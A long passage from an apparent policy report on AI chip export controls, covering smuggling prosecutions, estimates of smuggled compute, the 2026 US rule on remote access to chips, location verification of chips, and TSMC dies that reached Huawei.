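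The broker, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, as reported in AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The co-founder has pleaded not guilty and the manager remains at large, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

This case also matters for quantifiability. In August 2025 Supermicro's own compliance staff counted 2,107 servers in a warehouse. Prosecutors say that these were dummies, non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China. In December 2025 Sun allegedly helped move serial-number labels onto dummies before a Commerce Department inspector visited. Chips are easy to count, but the count is reliable only if inspectors can tell working servers from dummies. Switching on a random sample of the servers would have been a much better test.

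In the most recent case, a grand jury indicted Greg Lui, who owns a technology company near Los Angeles. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) describes false paperwork and shipments through third countries. Prokerala's *US man charged in $300 million China tech case* (2026) identifies the countries as Malaysia and Singapore and dates the purchases to 2023 and 2024. EconoTimes reports that the paperwork looked valid when the servers left because shipments to either country did not require a license at the time.

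| Case | What prosecutors say reached China | Charges and pleas |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | 400 A100s | Four people charged, November 2025 |
| Texas | About $50 million of H100s and H200s | One man and his company pleaded guilty; two others charged |
| Supermicro | At least $510 million of servers | One guilty plea, one plea of not guilty, one defendant at large |
| Lui | More than $300 million of servers | One man charged, October 2026 |

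In March 2026, U.S. prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle millions of dollars' worth of chips through Thailand, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*. Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people in August and allege that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's newer B300 chips entered China.

Prosecutors say Lui made the purchases in 2023 and 2024, but he was not arrested until October 2026. A conviction may deter other sellers, but it doesn't bring back chips that are already in China.

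### How many chips got through

The amounts that prosecutors say reached China in the four cases add up to about $860 million. At roughly $30,000 per H100, that would buy about 29,000 H100-equivalents. If every server in the $2.5 billion of Supermicro purchases had gone to China, the total would be about 95,000.

Published estimates of all smuggling are much higher. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a report from the Center for a New American Security, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Epoch AI estimated that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled over the whole period through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The chips in the prosecutions would account for about 4 percent of Epoch AI's median on the lower of the two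 totals above and 14 percent on the higher.

Both ranges are wide because nobody can count smuggled chips directly. Researchers rely on court records, news reports and other partial evidence, and have to judge how much of the trade it covers.

Smuggled chips make up a small share of the world's AI compute but may make up a large share of China's. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute is about 3 percent of the AI compute sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Epoch's count of 1.1 million H100-equivalents in China probably leaves out smuggled chips. Adding the median estimate to that count would mean that smuggling supplied more than a third of the country's compute, with Epoch's range giving a share from about a fifth to three-fifths.

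A control that keeps 97 percent of the world's chips from leaking can therefore still leave its target with a lot of smuggled compute. But China would still have been far behind even at the upper end of Epoch's estimate, with about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, or 13 percent of the world's total.

It is also unclear how much of the smuggled compute Chinese developers can use together. The three Chinese sites that Epoch AI has measured in detail use either Huawei's chips or H20s, which Nvidia sold in China legally. If 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled in, enough for eight campuses the size of Huawei's at Horinger, they are in places the public census doesn't cover. They may be spread among many small buyers, which would make them less useful for frontier-scale training. But one scheme allegedly moved half a billion dollars of servers in three weeks, so some buyers could have received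 enough for a large cluster.

### What smuggled chips cost

Street prices are another kind of evidence. If the restrictions had no effect, an Nvidia chip would cost about the same in Shenzhen as in California, plus shipping. The harder chips are to smuggle, the more a Chinese buyer should have to pay.

The Financial Times (2025), in *Nvidia AI chips worth $1bn smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, reported that Chinese sellers were asking about $489,000 for a rack of eight B200s. That is roughly 50 percent above the American price, so a fixed budget buys about two-thirds as many chips. Buyers also go without the manufacturer's warranty and support. Chinese technology companies can afford the added expense.

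The newspaper put smuggling at $1 billion or more over three months. The later Supermicro indictment alleges that a single scheme accounted for half that amount in about three weeks of the same period, so the true total may have been well above $1 billion.

The premium on smuggled chips depends on both how hard they are to smuggle and what else a Chinese firm can get. A firm that can rent B200s in Malaysia at the market rate has little reason to pay a 50% premium to own them in China, unless it needs the chips there. Ending those rentals would push some buyers toward smugglers and make smuggling more profitable. Better Chinese chips or more licensed sales would have the opposite effect, so the premium could fall even if smuggling became no easier.

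### Nvidia and Megaspeed

Nvidia used to doubt that there was much smuggling but now acknowledges it. In December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Huang said Nvidia had not knowingly diverted chips or broken export rules (The Korea Times, 2026, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*).

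Much of the hearing was about Megaspeed, a company in Singapore that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, summarizes its history in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), drawing on reporting by The New York Times. In November 2023, three weeks after the United States banned sales to companies headquartered in China, a new Singaporean entity took ownership of Megaspeed. Four days after the change in ownership, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers at the time and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. The Chinese technology company Alibaba then agreed to become its main customer, lenders provided billions of dollars, and suppliers could ship chips to it without a license because on paper it was Singaporean.

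Huang told the senators that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China. Nvidia and the Justice Department are still investigating, and Huang said Megaspeed had blocked some attempts to inspect shipments. He also argued that Nvidia can't be held responsible for whom its customers sell to. McGuire thinks the hearing pointed to a serious compliance failure at Nvidia, whatever the company knew. By his account, Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept getting chips from other Nvidia customers.

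That last point counts against the idea that supply-chain concentration makes exclusion easy. Nvidia is one company and a regulator can watch it closely, but its chips pass through many server makers and resellers before reaching the final user. A refusal by Nvidia works only if all of them refuse too. McGuire also identifies a gap in American export controls, which don't stop anyone from selling AI chips to Chinese firms inside the United States.

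Senators repeatedly asked how many chips Megaspeed had received but did not get a number. Investigators should be able to work it out from the sales records of Nvidia and its customers. McGuire considers this the most important open question because the answer would show how much of the compute had gone to China and how much was still in Southeast Asia.

### Sales that the government allowed

Some Nvidia chips are in China because American rules allowed them. The H20s at Alibaba's Zhangbei site, for example, are a slower chip that the rules let Nvidia design for the Chinese market. In January 2026 the US government went further. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, began to consider case by case whether to license sales to China of chips as fast as the H200. Until then it had presumed that it would refuse.

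Under the January rule, a seller may ship China at most half as much of a chip as it ships to American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export. The newer B200 and B300 stayed off limits. Even so, the H200 is a large improvement on the H20. It does arithmetic about six or seven times as fast, which matches the H100, and it has more memory than an H100.

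The H200 is also one of the chips in the Texas and Florida cases. Hsu pleaded guilty to exporting H200s without a license, and three months later the government was willing to license them. Exporting them without permission is still a crime, but the change makes it difficult to judge excludability by counting the Nvidia chips in China. Only smuggled chips are evidence that the United States could not keep them out, and the count could now include chips it chose to license.

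One argument for selling is that Chinese developers who can buy Nvidia's chips have less reason to help Huawei improve its own. The argument against is that a later government or Congress could stop new deliveries, but the chips already in China would keep working for years. The AI Overwatch Act, one of the bills McGuire expected Congress to pass by the end of 2026, would reduce that risk for the newest chips. It would write the ban on Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200 and B300, into law for at least 18 months.

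### Why Chinese firms could rent

Renting was legal because of how American law defines an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network did not fall under its export rules, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Shipping a chip across a border counted as an export, but using a chip in Malaysia from Beijing did not, even if the user could not have bought the chip.

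At the December hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers were using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to speed up the development of their models (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). No one has published a good estimate of how much compute Chinese developers rent. Epoch AI counts chips by owner, so a chip that ByteDance rents in Malaysia would appear under the Malaysian data center's owner.

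Renting chips can serve a developer as well as buying them. The same number of chips completes a training run in the same time, and the developer can download the finished model from abroad. A control that covers sales but not rental mainly affects where the chips are located and who receives the rental income.

### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security changed its position in a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule aims to stop firms from using remote computing to get around the limits on physical shipments.

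The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a license to export or transfer advanced chips to a data center if the exporter knows that the data center will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. It also covers companies whose ultimate parent is in one of those countries, such as a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese firm. In US export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a supplier can't protect itself by not asking who will use the computing power.

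"Significant" means more than 12 million in total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip speed in US export rules, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. TPP is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the numbers. For an H100 it is about 989 × 16, or 15,800, so the threshold is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

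At 40 percent utilization, 760 H100s could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a hundred days. That is five times the compute used to train Covenant-72B, but a fifteenth of that used for Llama 3.1 405B. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take more than ten years. The limit therefore rules out frontier-scale training at any one site without a license, but Chinese firms can still rent chips for smaller jobs.

A developer might try to rent just under the limit at several sites. Ten such sites would have about 7,600 H100s, enough to supply two-thirds of Llama 3.1 405B's training compute in a hundred days, before any loss from spreading out the training. The bureau anticipated this and counts "linked data centers" together, meaning facilities networked to work as one. That clearly covers one company's connected sites, but it is less clear whether it covers ten unrelated cloud companies whose customer trains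 across them over the internet, as Covenant AI did. The ten owners might not know about one another, and each site would draw only about a megawatt, too little for outsiders to notice.

The rule also applies to changes after a sale. If a data center owner imports chips for local customers and later rents a significant volume to a Chinese firm, the owner must apply for a license at that point. Owners that already had such customers must get a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of the bureau's claims about the legal status of these older arrangements contestable, so owners may well dispute them.

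American power over a foreign data center comes from the threat of future restrictions. The United States can stop the owner of a data center in Johor from getting more chips, though it cannot switch off the ones already there. This threat is strong against a cloud company that plans to grow and would struggle to find equally good chips elsewhere. It is much weaker against a company that already has all the chips it wants, or that was set up to serve a single Chinese customer.

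To make diversion harder, the Bureau of Industry and Security also now requires a license for chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the seller files reports. Sales like those prosecutors describe in the Lui case, to a destination that needed no license, would now be reviewed. The bureau has also said it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, or downgrade their export status. The rule also limits Chinese chip designers' use of foreign factories, which became a problem when TSMC made chips for Huawei.

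### What losing rented chips would mean

The best available evidence of how much rental matters is a forecast by Moonshot, a Chinese developer that may lose access to it. The Business Times (2026), in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, cited unnamed sources in reporting that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it can no longer use overseas data centers at all. Moonshot has an interest in how people see the rule, though it isn't obvious whether it would gain more by exaggerating the damage or by playing it down.

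If the forecast is right, rental was providing a large share of Moonshot's compute, and neither smuggled nor Chinese chips could quickly replace it. Moonshot would still release models, but more slowly. Sastry and colleagues say compute governance can achieve roughly this kind of delay.

The rule also allows licenses, which officials will consider case by case, so Moonshot may keep some access. A government that can stop Chinese firms from renting chips may still choose not to, as the US did with H200 sales.

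### Knowing who the user is

If the United States were going to let Chinese firms use a certain amount of compute, renting it to them would be easier to reverse than selling them the chips. A cloud company can close an account in minutes and keep the chips, whereas nobody has a practical way to recover a server from a warehouse in China.

However, ending access doesn't undo what the user has already done. A firm that rented 100,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days and download the model. The cloud company therefore has to identify the customer before the work starts or soon after.

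Identifying who is using the chips is harder with a rental than with a sale. A large sale involves heavy crates, shipping papers and a delivery address, all of which investigators used in the smuggling cases. A rental produces no such evidence at the border. The provider sees an account, a payment and an amount of chip time, and the company named on the account may be acting for another.

The November rule therefore requires data centers and exporters to check who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. The Megaspeed case suggests this could be difficult. A supplier that checked only Megaspeed's registered owner, a newly formed Singaporean company, would have found nothing wrong. It would have had good reason to investigate further if it had also asked who Megaspeed's customers were and how a company with $5.7 million in cash could order billions of dollars of chips. Large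 cloud companies have the staff to do this, but small ones may not, and a provider that depends on a single Chinese customer has a strong incentive to accept a weak explanation.

The rule makes an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses what to show people on shopping sites and social media. These systems run on the same chips as language models, so the exception depends on how a customer uses the chips, not how many it rents. A Chinese social media company could legitimately rent far more than 760 H100s for recommendations and then move some of them to training a language model. The provider would have to understand its customer's work well enough to notice, but many cloud companies promise their customers privacy.

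### Checking where a chip is

Several proposals would have the chip itself report its location, so that officials don't have to rely on sellers and paperwork. The method is the one Scher and Thiergart suggest for international agreements, in which a chip answers a message from a server in a known place. The delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

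A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds must be within 750 kilometers of it. A reply from Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometers away, would take at least 17 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip look farther away. To make it look closer, the smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key and answer from a machine near the server. Current chips may not protect the key well enough to prevent this.

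Location checks would have been very useful in the Supermicro case. Someone can move a serial-number label from a server to a dummy, but the dummy has no key, so it can't answer a message. The Commerce Department's inspection took place seven months after the spring 2025 shipments, whereas a daily check would have revealed the missing servers within days, because they would have replied too slowly or not at all. A missing reply isn't proof of smuggling, since owners turn chips off for repairs and keep some off the internet for security. But if a few thousand chips all stopped replying soon after delivery, that would be a good reason to send an inspector, and it would show where to send one better than anything in the paperwork.

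The checks would not stop Chinese firms from renting chips abroad, because a rented chip in Malaysia, for example, is where its owner says it is. They would also do little about chips already in China, whose owners have no reason to install new software that reports the chips' location.

Nvidia has built its own software for locating chips, Reuters reported in December 2025. Because customers choose whether to install it, the software would not catch a buyer who intended to divert chips, though it could help an honest data center find stolen ones.

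The Chip Security Act, a bill first introduced in Congress in 2025, would require location checks on export-controlled chips and make sellers report signs of diversion. The Korea Times reported on December 3, 2026 that Congress was considering further chip controls. Two days later, McGuire expected three export control measures to pass by the end of the year. One is the AI Overwatch Act, and another, the MATCH Act, would tighten limits on chipmaking machines. As McGuire describes them, neither would require chips to report their location.

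## TSMC's chips for Huawei and the concentration of production

The smuggling cases involved finished chips that had already passed from Nvidia to server makers and resellers. Far fewer companies help make the chips, and one of them, TSMC, helps make nearly every leading AI chip. This should make the factory the easiest place to stop a sale. But in 2023 and 2024 TSMC made at least two million processors that ended up with Huawei, even though since 2020 it had needed an American license to supply Huawei.

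### From design to data center

Seven industries take part in turning a chip design into computing that a customer can use.

| Stage | Firms able to do it | Latest share |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | About a dozen | Nvidia, about 70 percent |
| EUV lithography machines | One | ASML, all |
| Fabrication of advanced processors | Three | TSMC, about 90 percent |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | Three | SK hynix, Samsung and Micron, nearly all |
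| Advanced packaging | One at large scale | TSMC, nearly all |
| Server assembly | Many | Spread among many firms |
| Cloud and data centers | Dozens | Five companies own 71 percent of AI compute |

A designer works out a chip's circuits and sends the layout to a manufacturer. The figure for Nvidia comes from Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). Nvidia keeps its position in large part because developers have written their programs for its chips. The Chinese developer DeepSeek judged that Huawei's chips and software were years from being a workable alternative, according to Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*.

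Manufacturers use light to print circuits onto disks of silicon called wafers. Printing the finest patterns requires EUV lithography machines, which took ASML decades to develop. Memory makers now want these machines too. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that large customers have offered to pay for the ones needed by SK hynix, a memory maker.

The manufacturer then cuts each wafer into dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC does about 90 percent of the world's advanced fabrication, and Samsung and Intel are its only close competitors. A new competitor would have to build a plant, which takes years, and then raise its yield, the share of dies that work. In a simple model, defects land on the wafer at random and a single defect ruins a die:

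yield = e^(−defects per cm² × die area in cm²)

The H100's die covers about 8 square centimeters. With one defect per 10 square centimeters, about 45 percent of such dies would work, compared with 90 percent of phone processors that cover 1 square centimeter. With three times as many defects, only 9 percent of the AI dies would work, compared with 74 percent of the phone processors. Real yields are better than these estimates because manufacturers can rescue some dies by switching off the damaged part. But the estimates show why a firm that makes phone processors successfully may be unable to make AI chips at a reasonable cost.

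HBM makers stack layers of memory and connect them with wires that run vertically through the silicon, which is difficult even for experienced firms. Samsung failed to break into the supply chain for Western AI chips and sold to Chinese customers instead, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis. In May 2026 all three HBM makers were effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expected the shortage to last through 2027. Memory has also become the largest cost in an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that it rose from 52 to 63 percent of the four largest designers' spending on components between early 2024 and late 2025.

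In advanced packaging, TSMC sets the processor and its memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because ordinary packaging can't fit enough connections between them. TSMC increased its capacity for this process, called CoWoS, from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later. Chip designers have good reason to stay with a supplier they trust, because a packaging fault can ruin expensive memory along with the processor.

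The number of firms grows again after packaging. Dell, Supermicro and many others build chips into servers, which takes much less specialized equipment than making the chips. Epoch AI cites a 2023 estimate that servers Nvidia assembled itself brought in only about 20 percent of its data center revenue. Most of the smuggling cases began in this part of the chain.

Ownership of AI compute has become more concentrated even though dozens of companies have entered the cloud business, which mainly requires money and electricity. By Epoch AI's count, the five largest owners' share rose from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025.

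### Where a regulator can count and stop chips

Concentration supports the other three properties of compute. Inspectors can count new chips at a few factories, a government can exclude a buyer by instructing a few sellers, and anyone looking for large clusters can start with the few companies that buy most of the chips.

Memory and packaging plants are the best places to count AI chips, because most of their output goes into those chips. According to Epoch AI's May 2026 data, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon took nearly all of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the second half of 2025, and 80 to 85 percent of CoWoS packaging after TSMC expanded it. They took only about 11 percent of advanced wafers, because phones and personal computers use these too. A company that orders HBM is therefore almost certainly building AI chips, but orders for advanced dies are usually for other products,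 so identifying AI chips at the fabrication stage requires examining the designs.

Counting components can also reveal unannounced purchases. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* compares the four designers' use of HBM with the total supply. In the last quarter of 2024, their use left about 38 percent of the supply unexplained, which fits reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling memory before an American ban. The unexplained share is only a rough guide, since it also includes unused supply and errors in Epoch's estimates.

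Koopmanschap and Barten think the supply chain is concentrated enough for inspectors to follow every new AI chip from fabrication, through testing and packaging, to a monitored data center. If tracking failed, governments could halt production, because there are so few plants. They also think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex. Their argument is plausible, but it depends on someone following the dies after they leave the factory, which nobody was doing in 2023.

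### How Huawei obtained the dies

American law applies to TSMC's plants in Taiwan because they use American machines and software. TSMC therefore couldn't legally make AI processors for Huawei without a license. The orders for Huawei's processors came from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer allied with Bitmain, a maker of cryptocurrency mining equipment. In a letter quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, calls Sophgo a front company for Huawei and dates the deliveries to 2023 and 2024. Sophgo denied in October 2024 having any business relationship with Huawei.

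An order like this may not have looked strange to TSMC, because one company often orders chips that another will use. Broadcom, for example, helps design Google's TPUs and places the manufacturing orders with TSMC. TSMC also supplied only the dies. If it had packaged them too, it would have seen that they were being combined with HBM, which would have been strong evidence that they were for AI.

The diversion came to light in the autumn of 2024, when TechInsights, a Canadian research firm, took apart one of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips and found a die made by TSMC. The die matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, according to two unnamed people cited by The Japan Times (2025). TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo. In November the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending China AI chips made with 7-nanometer or newer processes. (Smaller numbers indicate newer processes.) In January 2025 the department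 put Sophgo on the same restricted trade list as Huawei, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025).

### How many dies, and what they were worth

Government officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research organization in Washington, that TSMC had made more than 2 million dies and that Huawei had all of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. The other main estimate, from Patel and colleagues, is more than 2.9 million. TSMC's shipping records could confirm the number, but they are not public.

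Huawei's newer chip, the 910C, contains two of these dies. Two million dies would make a million 910Cs if none were lost, but the CSIS figures reported by Wccftech give about 750,000, which implies a loss of about a quarter. The table converts both estimates to H100 equivalents, with and without that loss, counting each 910C as 0.76 of an H100.

| | 2 million dies | 2.9 million dies |
|---|---|---|
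| 910Cs, if no dies are lost | 1,000,000 | 1,450,000 |
| H100-equivalents | 760,000 | 1,100,000 |
| 910Cs, if a quarter of the dies are lost | 750,000 | 1,090,000 |
| H100-equivalents | 570,000 | 830,000 |

Huawei put some of the dies into the older 910B instead. A 910B contains one die and is equivalent to about 0.35 of an H100, so this would change the totals only slightly.

Even the lowest figure in the table is close to Epoch AI's median estimate of all the compute smuggled into China through 2025, which is 660,000 H100-equivalents, and is about twenty times what prosecutors say reached China in the four largest smuggling cases. One customer of one factory may therefore have diverted as much compute as all the smugglers combined. This comparison slightly overstates the usable compute Huawei gained, because a smuggled H100 is ready to use, while Huawei still had to find memory for its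 dies and package them.

These dies seem to have supplied most of Huawei's AI business for two years. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced about 600,000 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs in 2024 and 2025, which would have required about 1.9 million working dies. After a quarter were lost, the dies TSMC delivered would have met between four-fifths and all of that need. Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that Huawei's output would have been much lower without TSMC's dies.

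### What TSMC could have checked

TSMC knew more about these dies than anyone else. It had the complete layout of each one and knew how many it had made and where it had sent them. Yet an outside laboratory was the first to discover the diversion, when it opened a finished product. By then, TSMC had delivered a very large number of dies.

Several checks might have caught the scheme earlier. TSMC could have estimated the die's computing speed from its layout and compared it with the limits in US export rules. It could also have asked Sophgo who was buying the finished chips. A company that sold two million AI processors would have had large customers, and calling a few of them might have exposed the scheme. Following a sample of the dies to the packaging plant would have been better, because it would not have depended on Sophgo's honesty.

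TSMC earned money from each order, and the rules at the time did not require it to prove that an unfamiliar customer's chip was harmless. The concentration of production put one company in a position to check, but did not give it a strong enough reason to do so.

Concentration was much more useful after the discovery, because the Commerce Department could cut off this supply with an order to one company, whereas a typical smuggling case closes one of many routes. The order did not recover the dies Huawei already had, which Patel and colleagues expected in September 2025 to last up to nine more months.

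### Memory bought before a deadline

Huawei also needed HBM, which only three companies made in large quantities. On December 2, 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced restrictions on HBM sales to China, but weakened them by giving companies until December 31 to comply fully. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks of HBM, worth about $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers that month.

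A 910C uses eight stacks, so one month's shipments were enough for about 875,000 910Cs. Patel and colleagues estimate that China bought 13 million stacks in all, enough for 1.6 million. This is slightly more than Huawei would have needed to use every die it got from TSMC, even on the higher estimate of the number of dies.

Samsung's sales were legal until the deadline, so nobody had to deceive the company. Regulators could easily have instructed three suppliers on the day of the announcement, and a rule that took effect immediately would have stopped most of the December shipments. It might not have prevented earlier stockpiling, because the press had discussed the restrictions for months.

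The supply of HBM fell sharply after the ban took effect, but some still got through. Patel and colleagues say two companies sent it to China attached to chips that didn't work, so that buyers could remove the memory. They believe this particular trade has stopped.

### A billion-dollar penalty that has not arrived

In April 2025 The Japan Times reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. The law allows penalties of up to twice the value of the illegal sales, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei*, so a $1 billion penalty would require at least $500 million in sales. That is about $170 to $250 per die under the two estimates of the number of dies. The Commerce Department normally begins by sending the company a letter listing the violations, and there was no public sign of one at that point.

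TSMC does not appear to have paid any penalty since. In February 2026 BIS (2026) fined Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, about $252 million for illegal exports to China, and called this the second-highest penalty in its history. The hard drive maker Seagate had paid $300 million in 2023 for sales to Huawei, so if TSMC had also paid $1 billion by then, the Applied Materials penalty would have ranked third or lower. No TSMC settlement has become public since.

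### Making the factory responsible

BIS changed the rules for chip manufacturers more quickly. In January 2025 it issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, often called the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. A foundry is a company, such as TSMC, that makes chips to other firms' designs. The rule puts the burden of proof on foundries, which have the best access to the evidence. They must presume that an advanced processor is subject to the AI chip controls unless an approved or authorized company designed it or they can show that it falls outside the controls.

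In May 2025 BIS said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a separate set of chip restrictions that the previous administration had linked to the foundry checks. More than a year later, Moolenaar wrote in a 2026 letter that this made it unclear whether TSMC still had to check unapproved designers outside China before sending them unpackaged dies. Many companies seemed to be following the stricter reading, and he asked BIS to confirm it.

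Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries posed a related problem. In June 2026, two senators, one from each party, asked the administration to stop foundries from making advanced AI chips for these subsidiaries, according to Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026). Patel and colleagues claimed in 2025 that Huawei was still using shell companies to get network switches and data center processors from TSMC, some made with its 5-nanometer process. They presented this as their belief and published little evidence. But The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) cites a source who says that some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7-nanometer process as late as November 2026.

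The November 2026 rule on rented chips also covers foundries. Morrison Foerster says the rule narrows the ways a foundry can overcome the presumption when the designer is not approved or authorized. TSMC can no longer clear designs from the affected Chinese customers by checking the designs' computing power itself. Morales (2026) adds in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* that foundries may no longer rely on customers' specifications.

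TSMC responded within days. The Straits Times reports that the company told staff to halt affected Chinese orders at 16 nanometers and below unless the customer had an American license. These customers can generally still order 28- and 40-nanometer chips, as long as the chips don't use HBM or advanced packaging. TSMC now also looks more closely at customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packaging firms and shipping routes, including for orders placed through other countries, and these checks might well have exposed Sophgo.

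The new rule also restricts a lot of harmless business. The 16-nanometer process is about ten years old, and Morales warns that the rule could disrupt the supply of chips for phones, televisions and cars. The government's list of approved designers includes Nvidia, AMD, Apple and two Taiwanese firms, but no firms from mainland China. A more precise rule would let low-risk Chinese designs through after inspection, but someone would have to judge each design correctly, which did not happen in the Sophgo case.

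### More designers, the same factories

Chip design is becoming less concentrated. Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are investing in their own chips, and Tom's Hardware cites a forecast that shipments of custom AI chips would grow 44.6 percent in 2026, compared with 16.1 percent for general-purpose ones such as Nvidia's. Servers with custom chips would make up 27.8 percent of AI server shipments that year. According to Epoch AI, Google already owned more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, mostly because of its custom chips, called TPUs.

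A government that watched only Nvidia would therefore miss a growing share of the market. It could still monitor production, since TSMC makes the chips for all five companies. But specialist firms such as Broadcom, Marvell and Alchip help with the designs, so a foundry may have to look beyond the company placing an order to learn who will own the chips.

The spread of chip design to more companies could even make smuggling harder. Google and Amazon put most of the chips they design in their own data centers, so fewer chips reach the resellers that appear in the smuggling cases. Chinese firms could still try to rent these chips, which makes checks on cloud customers more important.

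AI chips will probably take up a growing share of chip fabrication. Epoch AI expects advanced wafers to become a more serious bottleneck as Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, moves to the 3-nanometer process. If AI chips take up more of TSMC's output, a buyer trying to divert an AI order will have fewer phone and computer chips to hide it among.

### New plants in more countries

Governments have spent heavily to bring chipmaking to their own territory, but most of the new advanced plants belong to the same few firms. In March 2025 TSMC, whose first Arizona plant was already in production, announced three more plants and two packaging facilities there. That October, Nvidia and TSMC presented the first Arizona-made wafer for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but the dies still had to be packaged in Taiwan, so the United States remained dependent on Taiwan for the finished chips.

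Samsung offers more of an alternative to TSMC. In July 2025 it agreed to make AI chips for Tesla at a new plant in Texas. If Samsung can achieve good yields there, fabrication could spread among firms as well as countries. Memory production is already split among two South Korean companies and one American one.

For a regulator, a TSMC plant in Arizona differs from one in Taiwan mainly in who has authority over the site. American inspectors could visit it without Taiwan's permission, and an earthquake or a war in Taiwan would not stop its production. However, TSMC would still decide which orders to accept and would still keep the records of where the dies went. If its checks are weak, a fraudulent customer could get past them in either country.

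## Huawei's Ascend chips and a second supply chain

Since TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo in 2024, Huawei has had to rely mostly on Chinese manufacturers for its Ascend chips, apart from the foreign parts it stockpiled or can smuggle. If those manufacturers can eventually supply everything it needs, there will be two supply chains for AI chips, and American rules will control only one.

### Making chips without EUV machines

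Huawei's main manufacturer is SMIC, China's leading foundry. SMIC has no EUV machines, so it uses older ones that print with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. DUV light has a wavelength of 193 nanometers, compared with 13.5 for EUV, and can't draw the finest lines in one exposure. SMIC therefore uses multipatterning, which means splitting a layer's pattern among several masks and exposing the wafer once for each, so that the lines from one exposure fall between those from another.

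Every extra exposure takes machine time, so the same machines finish fewer wafers. The exposures also have to line up almost perfectly, because a small error can ruin a die. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) cite reports that fewer than half of SMIC's 7-nanometer dies work, compared with 90 percent of TSMC's. Epoch AI's analysis of Huawei's plans found that SMIC's best process fits 113 million transistors on a square millimeter, about half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep a twofold lead through 2030.

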